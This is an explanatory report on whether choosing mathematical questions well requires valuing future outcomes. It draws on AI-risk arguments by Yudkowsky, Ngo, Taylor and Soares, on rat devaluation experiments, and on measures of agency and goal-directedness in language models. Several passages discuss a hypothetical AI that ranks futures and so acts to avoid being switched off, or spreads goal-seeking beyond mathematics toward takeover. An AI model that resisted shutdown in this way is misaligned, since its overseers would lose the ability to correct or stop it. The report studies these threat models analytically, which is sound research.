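# Choosing mathematical questions: does it require valuing future outcomes?

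## What choosing a mathematical question involves

Problem choice in mathematics has three parts: selecting which questions to pursue, dropping lines of work that look unpromising, and judging which results would matter if someone obtained them. Mathematicians have always done this, mostly without writing down how, and since the 1970s programmers have tried to get computers to do parts of it.

People disagree about what choosing a mathematical question well requires. A mathematician may imagine what an answer would lead to and prefer that future to the alternatives. Or they may rely on a feel for good questions, developed over years of practice, without imagining those futures. The difference matters for AI risk because some writers hold that highly capable cognition must be consequentialist, meaning that it selects actions and thoughts by their expected results (this is separate from the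 ethical theory of the same name). A system that ranks futures to find good theorems might also rank the futures in which people switch it off. If learned taste or copying is enough, people could get much of the mathematics without building a system that steers toward some futures over others.

### Selecting, dropping and judging importance

Proving a statement that somebody else has supplied differs from choosing a question, because the target is fixed. Whether the proof succeeds doesn't depend on whether anybody needed the statement. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four AI systems on this kind of task. They used ten problems from mathematicians' own research, which those mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they hadn't published. Each system got the statements as text files and had 24 hours, with no further human contact, and expert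 referees then graded the proofs. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade.

Humans chose all the problems before the test began. The organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages, and they rejected one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. Abouzaid and colleagues argue that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things, but they acknowledge that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure it. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) note that discovery systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improved on known results but also depended on people, who had posed the targets or designed the heuristics.

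Mathematicians mostly have no list of questions to pick from. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that they have to come up with questions and definitions themselves and decide which results are worth stating, and that these choices change the framework they work in. A machine can produce even a very strong result without doing any of this selecting. When an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 2026, it answered a question that Erdős had posed, inside an existing framework.

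Dropping is harder to separate from proving. A mathematician can drop a whole question or only one approach to it, and anyone searching for a proof constantly drops approaches. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes a "nose" for whether one is making progress, which lets a person prune the tree of possible arguments. For example, if each step offered ten continuations and the proof took eight steps, there would be 100 million paths. Someone who could discard eight of the ten continuations on sight at each step, without discarding the right one, would have 256 left.

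Gowers thought that language models did not yet have this nose to the degree humans do. In his exchanges with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, the model often reported that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no obvious progress. This is one expert's impression from August 2026, and he expected it to become outdated quickly.

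A mathematician can at least judge an approach to a given statement by whether it gets closer to proving it. There is no such test for dropping a whole question, which makes sense only given some view of what else the mathematician could spend the time on and how valuable the answer would have been.

Choosing a question also involves judging its importance. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay on the mathematics site of Washington University in St. Louis, defines mathematical taste as a learned and partly unspoken model that predicts which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful. In this account, fruitful directions generate more mathematics, connect areas and last. The essay also lists signs that a reader can look for in a text, such as one idea explaining several things that had seemed separate, or a simple idea producing many results. It calls taste a bet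 about future value, which nobody can fully confirm until they have pursued the work.

Researchers who try to quantify this usually measure interestingness, the degree to which someone judges a statement or concept worth developing. Each system measures it differently, and difficulty is a poor substitute for it. Mishra and colleagues asked 63 crowdsourced participants to rate contest problems for interest and difficulty. On average, a participant's difficulty ratings accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in their interest ratings. Contest problems are very different from research, so this shows only that people readily distinguish interest from difficulty.

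### Why anybody has to choose

Proving everything would not remove the need to choose problems. In a formal system, a proof is a string of symbols that a program can check. A machine could therefore go through all strings in order of length, check each one, and print the conclusion of every valid proof. Given unlimited time, it would print every provable statement, though not the true statements that Gödel showed have no proof. But most of the printed statements would be of no interest, so mathematicians would still have to choose which ones to study.

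Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, give a specimen. They wrote a short script that generated and machine-verified the following identity:

Γ(1/2)²/π + (e^(iπ) + 2)(φ² − φ)(−2ζ(0)) = exp(1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …)

The equation is 1 + 1 = 2, written using the Gamma function, Euler's identity, the golden ratio φ and the Riemann zeta function. The first term equals 1, each of the three bracketed factors equals 1, and the series on the right adds up to the logarithm of 2. A proof checker accepts it exactly as it would accept a deep theorem, and there are infinitely many others like it.

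Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics humans discover and value is a vanishingly small part of all valid deductions, and that it differs from the rest in how well it compresses through layers of definitions and lemmas. They measured this compression in Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics. Expanding every definition in one entry there would produce about 10^104 primitive symbols.

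One model represents formal deduction in general as strings in which order matters, and human mathematics as collections in which only the count of each symbol matters. With two symbols and a length of 100, there are about 10^30 possible strings but only 101 possible collections. Data from Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics, fit the model of human mathematics. The data don't test the larger space of possible deductions, which comes from the theory, because Mathlib contains only mathematics that people chose to write down.

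Li and colleagues prove, in a formal model, that even a perfect proof checker does not help distinguish valuable statements from trivial ones. In their model, a generator produces statements, the checker tests their validity, and a hidden subset of the valid statements is valuable. The generator learns about value only from examples, as if reading the literature, which contains a fraction α of the valuable statements. The checker lets the generator avoid asserting anything invalid, but it returns the same verdict on every valid statement, whether valuable or trivial.

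They then ask how much of the valuable set a generator can be guaranteed to cover. For a family of hard cases they construct, the best possible guarantee is α/2 if the generator may emit only finitely many trivial statements, and 1 − α/2 if it may emit infinitely many. If α is 0.2, these guarantees are 0.1 and 0.9. In the second case, the trivial statements can still become an arbitrarily small share of the output.

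These are worst-case guarantees in the limit, and nobody knows α for real mathematics. In the model, the generator also learns what is valuable only from examples. The model therefore shows that checking can't select the valuable statements, but it leaves open whether working out what a statement would lead to could improve on choosing from examples alone.

Philosophers of mathematics reach a similar conclusion without the formalism. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. They recount Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any proposition is true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, because new methods and concepts come from the struggle to find proofs. If that is right, a question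 can be worth choosing for the methods and concepts that trying to answer it will produce, even if the attempt fails.

### Three ways to make the same decision

Suppose three choosers look over the same open problems and settle on the same one. They may have got there quite differently.

Outcome-directed choice means choosing an option because the chooser represents what would follow from it and ranks that result above those of the alternatives. This report calls such a chooser a planner. For each problem, a planner works out what a solution would make possible, how likely a solution is, and how much time and effort the attempt would take, then compares the problems on that basis.

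A stored value is a score for a kind of option, learned from past experience, that the chooser uses without working out the consequences again. For example, someone whose work on extremal graph problems has gone well for twenty years may feel drawn to the next one without thinking about where it leads.

Imitation means choosing what the people in the training data would choose, whatever their reasons were. A language model trained on thousands of survey articles can name the problems experts call central, even if it cannot identify what solving any of them would make possible.

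Outcomes influence all of these ways of choosing, which is why they are easy to confuse. The planner considers possible outcomes when making the choice. The stored-value chooser relies on a score that rose earlier, when problems of a certain kind turned out well. Outcomes influence the imitator indirectly, through experts who may have been planning, following habit, or copying each other.

Mathematicians can't settle by introspection which of these they do. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that to invent is to choose, but then qualified this. The word "choose" suggested to him a purchaser looking over samples, and there would be too many samples to examine in a lifetime. In the passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, he says that the sterile combinations never present themselves to the inventor's mind, so they are removed before any comparison begins. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*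 describes strong chess players similarly, as pruning by taste before they calculate anything. That sounds like stored value, but the same essay calls taste a prediction of what will prove fruitful, which sounds like planning. A prediction can involve either, depending on whether the chooser works it out afresh from what would follow or bases it on how similar choices have turned out before.

Gowers gives a reason to expect imitation to do worse at dropping than at selecting, though he doesn't use these terms. Published proofs are tidied up and leave out the paths their discoverers abandoned, so a model trained on them has few examples of giving up to learn from. Humans don't see many either, and Gowers suggests that they learn when to give up largely by doing research rather than by emulating others. One form of such learning could be building up scores from one's own successes and failures.

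In practice, a chooser can also mix the methods. A planner needs estimates, and a mathematician's sense that they have a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem is probably a learned hunch. The mathematician is still a planner if they use that hunch to compare what the options would lead to.

### Three problems and a counterexample

Suppose an attempt on any of three open problems takes 1 unit of effort, measured on the same scale as mathematical worth, and a failed attempt yields nothing (this ignores Rav's point, to keep the arithmetic short). The expected net value of an attempt is the chance of success times the value of a solution, minus the effort.

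| Problem | Chance of success | Value if solved | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 5 | 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 |

The planner picks B despite the long odds. A solution to B is worth 3 for its own sake and another 27 because it would supply one missing step in the proof of a much larger theorem that everybody hopes is true.

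The other two choosers may well pick B too. Perhaps hard steps in ambitious programmes have turned out well in the past, so problems like B have a stored score of 2.0 and problems like C have 0.5. The experts in the imitator's training data may talk about B more than anything else. Someone who saw only the three decisions couldn't tell the choosers apart.

Then somebody finds a counterexample to the larger theorem. B is as hard as before, but its value falls from 30 to 3, so its expected net value is now 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7. The planner recalculates and moves to C without having to learn from a disappointing attempt at B.

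The stored score for B is still 2.0 because nothing has updated it. Suppose each new result moves the score a tenth of the way toward that result, and further attempts at B each return −0.7, the new average. B's score then falls below C's 0.5 after eight attempts. The imitator keeps choosing B as long as the experts in its data would have chosen it. If they wrote before the counterexample, that lasts until somebody trains the imitator on newer text.

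The devaluation test relies on this gap. It makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the chooser stops pursuing it before any new training. The result needs careful interpretation, because a chooser can drop B without planning. A stored score might belong to a narrower description, such as "a step toward a conjecture that is still open", which B no longer fits once the counterexample appears. An imitator may drop B because it has read about many mathematicians who abandoned a programme after its main conjecture was refuted. And a planner that hasn't heard about the counterexample, or hasn't connected it with B, will continue with B, as the other two normally would.

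## The argument that choosing questions well requires valuing outcomes

If a system using a stored score, or a well-read imitator, can choose the same problem as a planner, anyone who thinks good problem choice requires a planner needs to explain why. Much of the reasoning for that view goes back to a text chat between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo in September 2021. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it extremely difficult to align advanced AI with human aims. Ngo, an AI researcher, was less sure, partly because he thought a system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to pursue goals in it.

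Mathematics was one of their main test cases, but they focused on proving theorems and hardly discussed which theorems are worth proving. Applying their argument to the choice of problems therefore takes an extra step.

### Theorem proving, science and goals

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everybody. He imagined training a system to prove theorems it is given, perhaps by pitting a problem-setter against a solver. He expected it could far surpass human level without having any goals about the real world. Mathematics seemed to him much closer to pattern recognition than running a company is, since a chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. The problem-setter in his example already chooses questions, but neither man discussed this.

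Yudkowsky answered that his view ruled out very little. If the world's survival depended on a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, one could try to build a shallow mind that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns through self-play and searched very deeply with them. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it might.

Yudkowsky denied that mathematics, as humans do it, is free of goals, since people want to prove subtheorems on the way to proving theorems. He argued that even a mathematician built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would need something to direct its search, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does when it looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. He described such thinking in general as a search for inputs that lead to highly rated results, where one function turns inputs into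 results and another rates the results. In a proof, the input might be a candidate lemma, the result whatever follows from it, and the rating how much closer that brings the prover to the theorem.

Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous to automate than theorem proving, because people have to understand and judge the output and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. The system may also have to invent experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose effects would distinguish the hypotheses. Ngo replied that modelling the world comes in degrees, and that some physics is almost inseparable from mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would be meaningfully less dangerous if it only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run.

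Choosing a mathematical question is like designing an experiment in that both are decisions about what to find out. But the mathematician has no apparatus to set up, and the answer doesn't depend on events in the world.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what a system could learn by imitation. Ngo asked about a future language model that could sustain a reasonable position in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new. He thought a model that had read them somewhere could do this without being able to do science. In his view, real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages, and much of the published literature is rearranged sentences. Ngo pointed out that this made it hard to find a test whose result they would predict differently, since Yudkowsky wouldn't accept well-reviewed papers as evidence.

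If people learn the skill mainly through apprenticeship, a system that only reads papers will have little to imitate. But the skill need not be planning. A student whose supervisor repeatedly says "don't bother with that one" may acquire a good set of stored values without any explicit account of where the questions would have led.

### Choosing which thoughts to think

Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, later applied consequentialism to cognition. She grants that some problems, such as multiplying large numbers, don't require consequentialism. People judge solutions to other problems, such as fixing a sink, by a consequence in the world, in this case whether the sink works afterwards.

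Taylor uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A proof is correct or incorrect by the rules of a formal system, whatever its effect on the world. But the mathematicians looking for one had to consider how thinking a certain thought would help their later thinking. They also considered material consequences, such as whether writing something down or talking to a colleague would help. Taylor argues that an AI might not consider material consequences, but that on hard enough problems it will do better if it plans which thoughts are likely to be fruitful.

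In 1847, for example, Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of the theorem that split the equation into factors using complex numbers. Joseph Liouville promptly asked whether numbers of that kind factor into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do. In general they don't, so the proof failed. Liouville's question was the right one to ask because the rest of the proof depended on the answer. Anyone who could see that would check the factorization before refining the details.

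Steven Byrnes, who models the brain to study AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, he describes a "Thought Generator", roughly the cortex, as part of an actor-critic system, in which one part proposes and another evaluates. He argues that decisions require comparisons in sequence as well as in parallel. In a sequential comparison, a person thinks of one thing, then another, and compares the two thoughts.

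A mathematician might imagine spending the year on problem B or on problem C, and find B more attractive. That attraction may be a stored value, even though imagining the two years resembles planning, because the critic in an actor-critic system learns its evaluations from past reward. Byrnes's picture therefore supports the idea that people choose their thoughts by evaluating them, but it doesn't imply that they calculate the value of each imagined future from scratch.

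### The argument in four steps

Put together and applied to problem choice, these ideas give roughly the following argument:

1. A question's worth lies in what its answer makes possible.
2. Choosing questions well therefore needs a representation of those effects and a ranking of them.
3. Representing and ranking effects is outcome-directed cognition.
4. A system that is good at this in mathematics will end up doing it outside mathematics too.

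Yudkowsky would add "by default" to this claim. He told Ngo repeatedly that he was describing what people are likely to get from the AI methods they have, and that someone with enough understanding could build almost any kind of mind. So refuting him would require showing that ordinary training tends to produce AIs that choose questions well without ranking outcomes, not just that such AIs are possible.

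### Whether worth lies in what an answer makes possible

Mathematicians talk this way, and most of problem B's value in the previous section came from the larger theorem. But a problem's value may come from the attempt to solve it rather than from the answer, as Rav thought, in which case it is very hard to foresee.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how hard it is to tell in advance which questions will be fruitful. Gauss wrote to a friend in 1816 that it had little interest for him as an isolated statement, because he could easily write down many others like it that nobody could prove or refute. He was right that little follows from the statement itself. But work on it helped develop algebraic number theory, and Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s established a large part of a conjecture linking elliptic curves to modular forms, a result that matters far more than the theorem does.

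Gauss judged the statement by a feature he could see, its isolation. A planner in 1816 would probably have done no better, because the useful consequences depended on mathematics that didn't exist yet. This mostly leaves the claim about worth intact, but it makes it harder to believe that people who choose well do so by representing the effects that turn out to matter.

### Choosing by present features

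Even if a question's worth lies entirely in the future, a chooser can predict it from features visible now. Suppose that 20 of 100 open questions are fruitful, and that some feature, such as linking two separate fields, appears in 60% of the fruitful ones and 10% of the rest. Then 12 fruitful questions and 8 unfruitful ones have it. A chooser that picks only questions with this feature will pick a fruitful one 60% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice, even if it has no idea what any answer would lead to.

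Several people are looking for such features. Krenn and Champion (2026) propose a research programme to translate aims of science, including curiosity, surprise and interest, into objectives that a computer can calculate and that don't centre on humans. Another candidate that doesn't obviously require a preference about the future is expected information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty.

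Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that this will be enough. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a driver who memorises rules such as "sharp left at the gas station" with one who learns a street map and can plot a route for a journey they have never made. The driver with the map can handle new journeys much sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system likewise gains a lot when it moves from memorised responses to a model of the world, a search through plans and a way of evaluating their outcomes. They add that small amounts of planning are useful long before a system plans well, so there is steady pressure towards planning.

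Research questions are new by definition, so this argument has some force, though how much depends on how general the features are. A feature like "resembles the extremal graph problems that went well for me" won't help in a new field, but "links two separate fields" might. A planner also has to rely on general clues, because nobody can build a complete map of undiscovered mathematics.

The supplement also has a story about dropping a failed approach. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to catch on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight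 in.

The second wasp looks much more purposeful, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she may just have been following a higher-level rule about skipping steps when a script runs into trouble. A mathematician who abandons an approach after three failures could be following a similar rule.

### The rejoinder that taste is stored consequences

A defender of the argument can reply that features of this kind are useful guides only because somebody once paid attention to outcomes. People have to learn, for example, that questions linking two fields tend to be fruitful. On this view, taste is a summary of past consequences formed during training, so a chooser with good taste is still valuing outcomes.

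Yudkowsky made a similar point about cats when Ngo asked where in a cat's brain the consequentialism was. He answered that when a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may follow all over its brain, and the cat later uses the adjusted patterns without any obvious search. These patterns all serve to catch mice because earlier successes and failures shaped them. Someone who looked only for the parts of the brain that search would therefore miss much of what makes the cat good at hunting.

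This seems right as an account of where useful habits come from, but it fits mathematicians less well than cats. A cat soon finds out whether it has caught the mouse. A mathematician may work seriously on a few dozen problems in a career, and it can take thirty years to see which results mattered, so mathematicians get very little feedback from which to learn to judge importance. Much of their taste presumably comes from teachers and the literature, so it mostly reflects how other people's work turned out.

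The larger difficulty is that the rejoinder makes "valuing outcomes" too broad to support the worry about shutdown. If the phrase includes any chooser whose scores were shaped by outcomes at some point, hardly anybody would deny that good problem choice involves it. But the cat's patterns don't let the cat compare futures it has never met, and stored mathematical taste gives no particular reason to expect a system to foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. The worry makes sense if the phrase means working out consequences afresh and ranking them, but then successful choice by stored taste is a counterexample to the claim that choosing well requires valuing outcomes.

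Yudkowsky might say that learned taste can guide a chooser only so far, and that the most valuable questions lie beyond that limit. He did tell Ngo that humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this is part of why humans have spaceships. The claim that learned taste has such a limit needs evidence about those who actually choose questions.

### Peirce and Laudan on what to pursue

Philosophers of science faced the same question long before anyone worried about AI, and two of their best-known answers differ in just this respect.

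Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and logician, made pendulum measurements of gravity for the US Coast Survey. In an 1879 note on what he called the economy of research, he asked how to spend a fixed amount of money, time and energy to gain the most valuable addition to knowledge. His answer, simplified a little, was to compare what a little more effort would gain on each question. Early improvements in a measurement are usually easy and useful, but later ones take more effort and matter less.

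Suppose successive months on question P are worth 10, 8 and 6, and successive months on question Q are worth 7, 6 and 5. Someone with three months should spend two on P and one on Q. They leave P even though it is going well, because a third month there is worth 6 and a first month on Q is worth 7. In later writings, Peirce added that choosing what to investigate should take account of the effect on other projects. He also thought an unlikely hypothesis could deserve an early trial if it would be easy to refute.

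A researcher who follows Peirce's rule is close to being a planner, because they compare the expected results of possible efforts. The rule is harder to apply in pure mathematics, where a failed proof attempt may not narrow anything like a margin of error.

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) separates the context of acceptance, in which scientists decide what to believe, from the context of pursuit, in which they decide what to work on. Scientists often work on theories they don't yet accept, and Laudan wanted to explain how this could be rational. He suggested that scientists should accept the research tradition that has been most effective at solving important problems so far, but can reasonably pursue the one currently making the fastest progress.

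Suppose an old tradition has solved 50 problems and now solves one a year, while a new one has solved 8 and now solves four a year, and all the problems are equally important. Laudan would advise accepting the old tradition for now and pursuing the new one. Following this advice requires only the new tradition's recent record, not a prediction of what it will discover. A stored value that rises with each success could be enough to guide the choice. But real problems differ in importance, so someone still has to weight them, which requires the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

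Peirce and Laudan were explaining what makes a choice reasonable, not how people make it. A mathematician could follow Peirce's rule by instinct, and a planner could adopt Laudan's because earlier forecasts had gone badly. Still, Laudan's proposal suggests that people can rationally choose what to pursue without ranking possible futures.

### Gowers on proving and choosing

In the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute in Toronto, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, Gowers argues that being good at proving statements is closely tied to knowing which ones are worth proving. In his view, a program that couldn't tell interesting statements from boring ones would be extremely limited in what it could prove. He therefore opposes a division of labour that would avoid the whole issue, in which humans, who have the taste, choose the statements and computers prove them. He connects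 this picture with an essay by the number theorist Akshay Venkatesh on automation in mathematics.

Yudkowsky's remark about subtheorems shows why a prover keeps choosing questions even when a human chose the final theorem. A long proof goes through many intermediate statements that nobody supplied, and the prover has to find these among an unlimited number of true but useless ones.

If Gowers is right, people can't build a very strong theorem prover that lacks mathematical taste. If taste also requires ranking outcomes, then strong provers would rank outcomes, even those whose builders never meant them to choose anything. Ngo's theorem prover would then be less safe than it sounds.

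But Gowers also claims in the same abstract that how interesting a statement is depends on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so teaching computers to recognise interest isn't hopeless. If those features can be found in mathematics as it stands, a program could learn to recognise them without forecasting anything. So one can accept that proving theorems requires taste and still doubt that taste involves ranking possible futures.

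Choosing a lemma also differs from choosing a research question, because only the lemma is chosen to help prove a given theorem. The First Proof test doesn't settle how closely the two abilities are connected, since nobody measured whether the systems that did well on it could tell an interesting statement from a boring one.

### Ranking theorems and ranking states of the world

Even if a chooser works out what each answer would lead to and ranks the results, it matters what kind of results those are.

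"If B is true, then the larger theorem follows" describes a logical relation between two statements, which holds at all times, whether or not anyone ever proves B. "Somebody proves B by next summer" describes a state of the world, which depends on mathematicians, computers and time. A system that scores questions only by logical relations has no reason to care whether people switch it off, because switching it off changes none of those relations. A system that prefers worlds in which B gets proved might have a reason to care, if it expects to be the one that proves B.

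Ngo drew a similar distinction. An AI could do consequentialist reasoning, by working out which plan would achieve a given goal in a hypothetical situation, without choosing its own outputs to achieve goals. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system might be somewhat safer. But he thought people would overestimate the difference, because anyone could give it the actual world as its hypothetical situation, and it would then produce dangerous plans without any internal change.

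That reply works less well against a system that handles only formal mathematics. Such a system has no model of the world to plan with, so someone would have to supply one as well as a new input. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal about the world from its training text.

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay by Soares, prompted a related dispute. According to one reply, a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. To tell the difference, one can ask the same question about Y. If the system still steers towards X, it wants something. If it just answers the new question, it may only be good at working out the consequences of actions. A mathematical version of this test would be to have a system rank problems by their use to number theory, then to topology, and look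 for a preference that persists in both rankings.

In practice, problem choice depends partly on facts outside mathematics. A planner needs to know the chance of success and the effort required, which are facts about the chooser and its future work. A system could perhaps get these numbers from someone else. But a system that runs its own research for months, and decides for itself when to give up, will probably need some model of what it will be doing later.

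### Whether the habit would spread beyond mathematics

Yudkowsky argued for spreading by using a comparison with cars. Someone could build an AI that drives only red cars, but driving red cars and driving blue cars take such similar skills that the first AI to succeed with red cars could probably drive both. He suggested that planning in mathematics and planning in the world are similarly related. Even so, he expected theorem proving to be among the slower routes to a system that could take over the world, and commercially profitable tasks to be much more dangerous.

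Taylor is more tentative here than she is about the choice of thoughts. She suggests that an AI might infer facts about the world from the problems people give it, because knowing where problems come from helps to solve them. It might also learn a general aim from mathematics, such as an aesthetic preference or a preference for keeping its options open, and then apply that aim elsewhere. She notes that such a system would probably do worse at its assigned problems than one that cared only about them, but that training might produce it more easily because it is simpler. She calls this part of her argument speculative, and thinks the danger is probably smaller for systems trained by machine learning, because the training so strongly rewards performance on the task itself. A system might also learn aims that apply only in certain contexts.

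In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean reliably steering the world towards particular outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. They don't claim that the AI would have desires in the human sense. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, accepts that a sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it. It focuses on the earlier question of whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. If wanting is defined by behaviour, that question is partly empirical. A system that chose excellent mathematical questions but showed no such steering anywhere else would be evidence against the idea that choosing questions well and wanting go together.

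Problem choice may nevertheless be more likely to spread than theorem proving is. A proof checker can reward a prover without human involvement, so a prover gains little from understanding people. No such checker exists for good questions, so anyone training a system to choose them will probably rely on human judgements of importance, either directly through ratings or indirectly through records such as citations. A system trained this way does better the more accurately it predicts what mathematicians will find important, so it benefits from modelling the people who judge it.

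## Tests that separate valuing an outcome from habit

Experimental psychologists had to distinguish valuing an outcome from habit in rats long before the same problem arose with theorem provers. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food and wants it, or because pressing has produced food so often that it has become a habit. Under ordinary conditions, the behavior looks the same. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing what the lever leads to and watching whether the rat still presses, or by examining the rat's brain. Researchers now use both methods on neural networks.

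### Making the food worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind free. The researchers then used illness to give the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food. The experimental group pressed it less than the control group.

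The control group is needed because illness might put a rat off pressing anything. Both groups had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. Withholding the food matters even more, because a rat that pressed, tasted the food and disliked it would be learning from a new experience, which can also change habits. Without food to taste, the rat has to connect the lever with the food and the food with its new value.

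Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats without the aversion. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies to a chooser at one stage of its experience with one kind of choice.

A later experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, shows a clear case of habit. Rats learned which of two levers earned food under each of two signals, and some then acquired an aversion to the food. When the levers delivered no food, these rats pressed the correct lever as much as the others did. Their dislike of the food reduced their pressing only once the levers delivered it again.

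Long training doesn't always make animals insensitive to outcome devaluation. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for a sugar solution became insensitive, but rats working for grain pellets did not, although both groups had performed similarly in training. Each group had only five rats.

### Working it out and looking it up

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gives the standard explanation of these results. It proposes that the brain has two ways of valuing an action, which correspond to this report's planner and stored value.

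In the rat's task, pressing the lever drops food into a tray, and entering the tray gets the food. A model-based controller stores what each action leads to and what the food is worth. To value a press, it works out that pressing puts food in the tray, that entering the tray lets the rat eat, and that eating is worth 1. If the food becomes worthless, the same calculation immediately gives 0.

A model-free controller stores one number, Q, for each action in each situation, and adjusts it after each experience:

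Q ← Q + α × (what followed − Q)

Here α is the learning rate, and "what followed" is either a reward or the stored value of the next step. After enough training, Q for pressing is close to 1. That number contains no information about food, so devaluing the food leaves it unchanged, as with the stored score for problem B.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses either model-based search or stored values, depending on which estimate is less uncertain. Model-based search makes better use of limited experience, because each observation immediately affects the value of every action that leads to the observed state, but every extra step of search adds error. Stored values are easy to look up but take longer to learn, because new information updates earlier steps in the sequence one at a time.

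In simulations, this rule made a well-practised lever press habitual but left two other actions sensitive to devaluation, as in real rats. One was entering the tray, which is only one step from the food. The other was pressing when the rat had two actions for two different foods, so it had less experience of each.

Lesion studies support the division. Rats with damaged dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to devaluation after only moderate training.

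Under this theory, mathematicians seem more likely to combine habit with working out outcomes than to rely on only one. They get little feedback over a career, which favours working out outcomes. But a question's payoff may lie many steps away, and errors accumulate over a long search, which favours habit.

### A causal definition of an agent

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned a similar idea into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

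Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the two probabilities for the cheese are swapped and the mouse knows this. If it starts going left, the location of the cheese was part of the reason for its choice. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

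The definition is more lenient than the devaluation test, because the mouse may learn about the change through repeated trials. A rat acting from habit would therefore qualify, since it would change its behaviour after eating the unpleasant food enough times. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to reward. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

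This makes the earlier argument about taste more precise. When outcomes have shaped a chooser's taste, the process that shaped it may count as an agent even if the resulting chooser does not.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A language model's weights are usually fixed during use, but it may respond differently if a user tells it that something has changed. Measuring how far a model pursues a goal has been difficult, partly because a model that fails at a task may simply lack the ability.

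Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing a model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model would build a 15 cm tower if it chose at random and a 17 cm tower if it used its abilities fully, and it builds a 16.5 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

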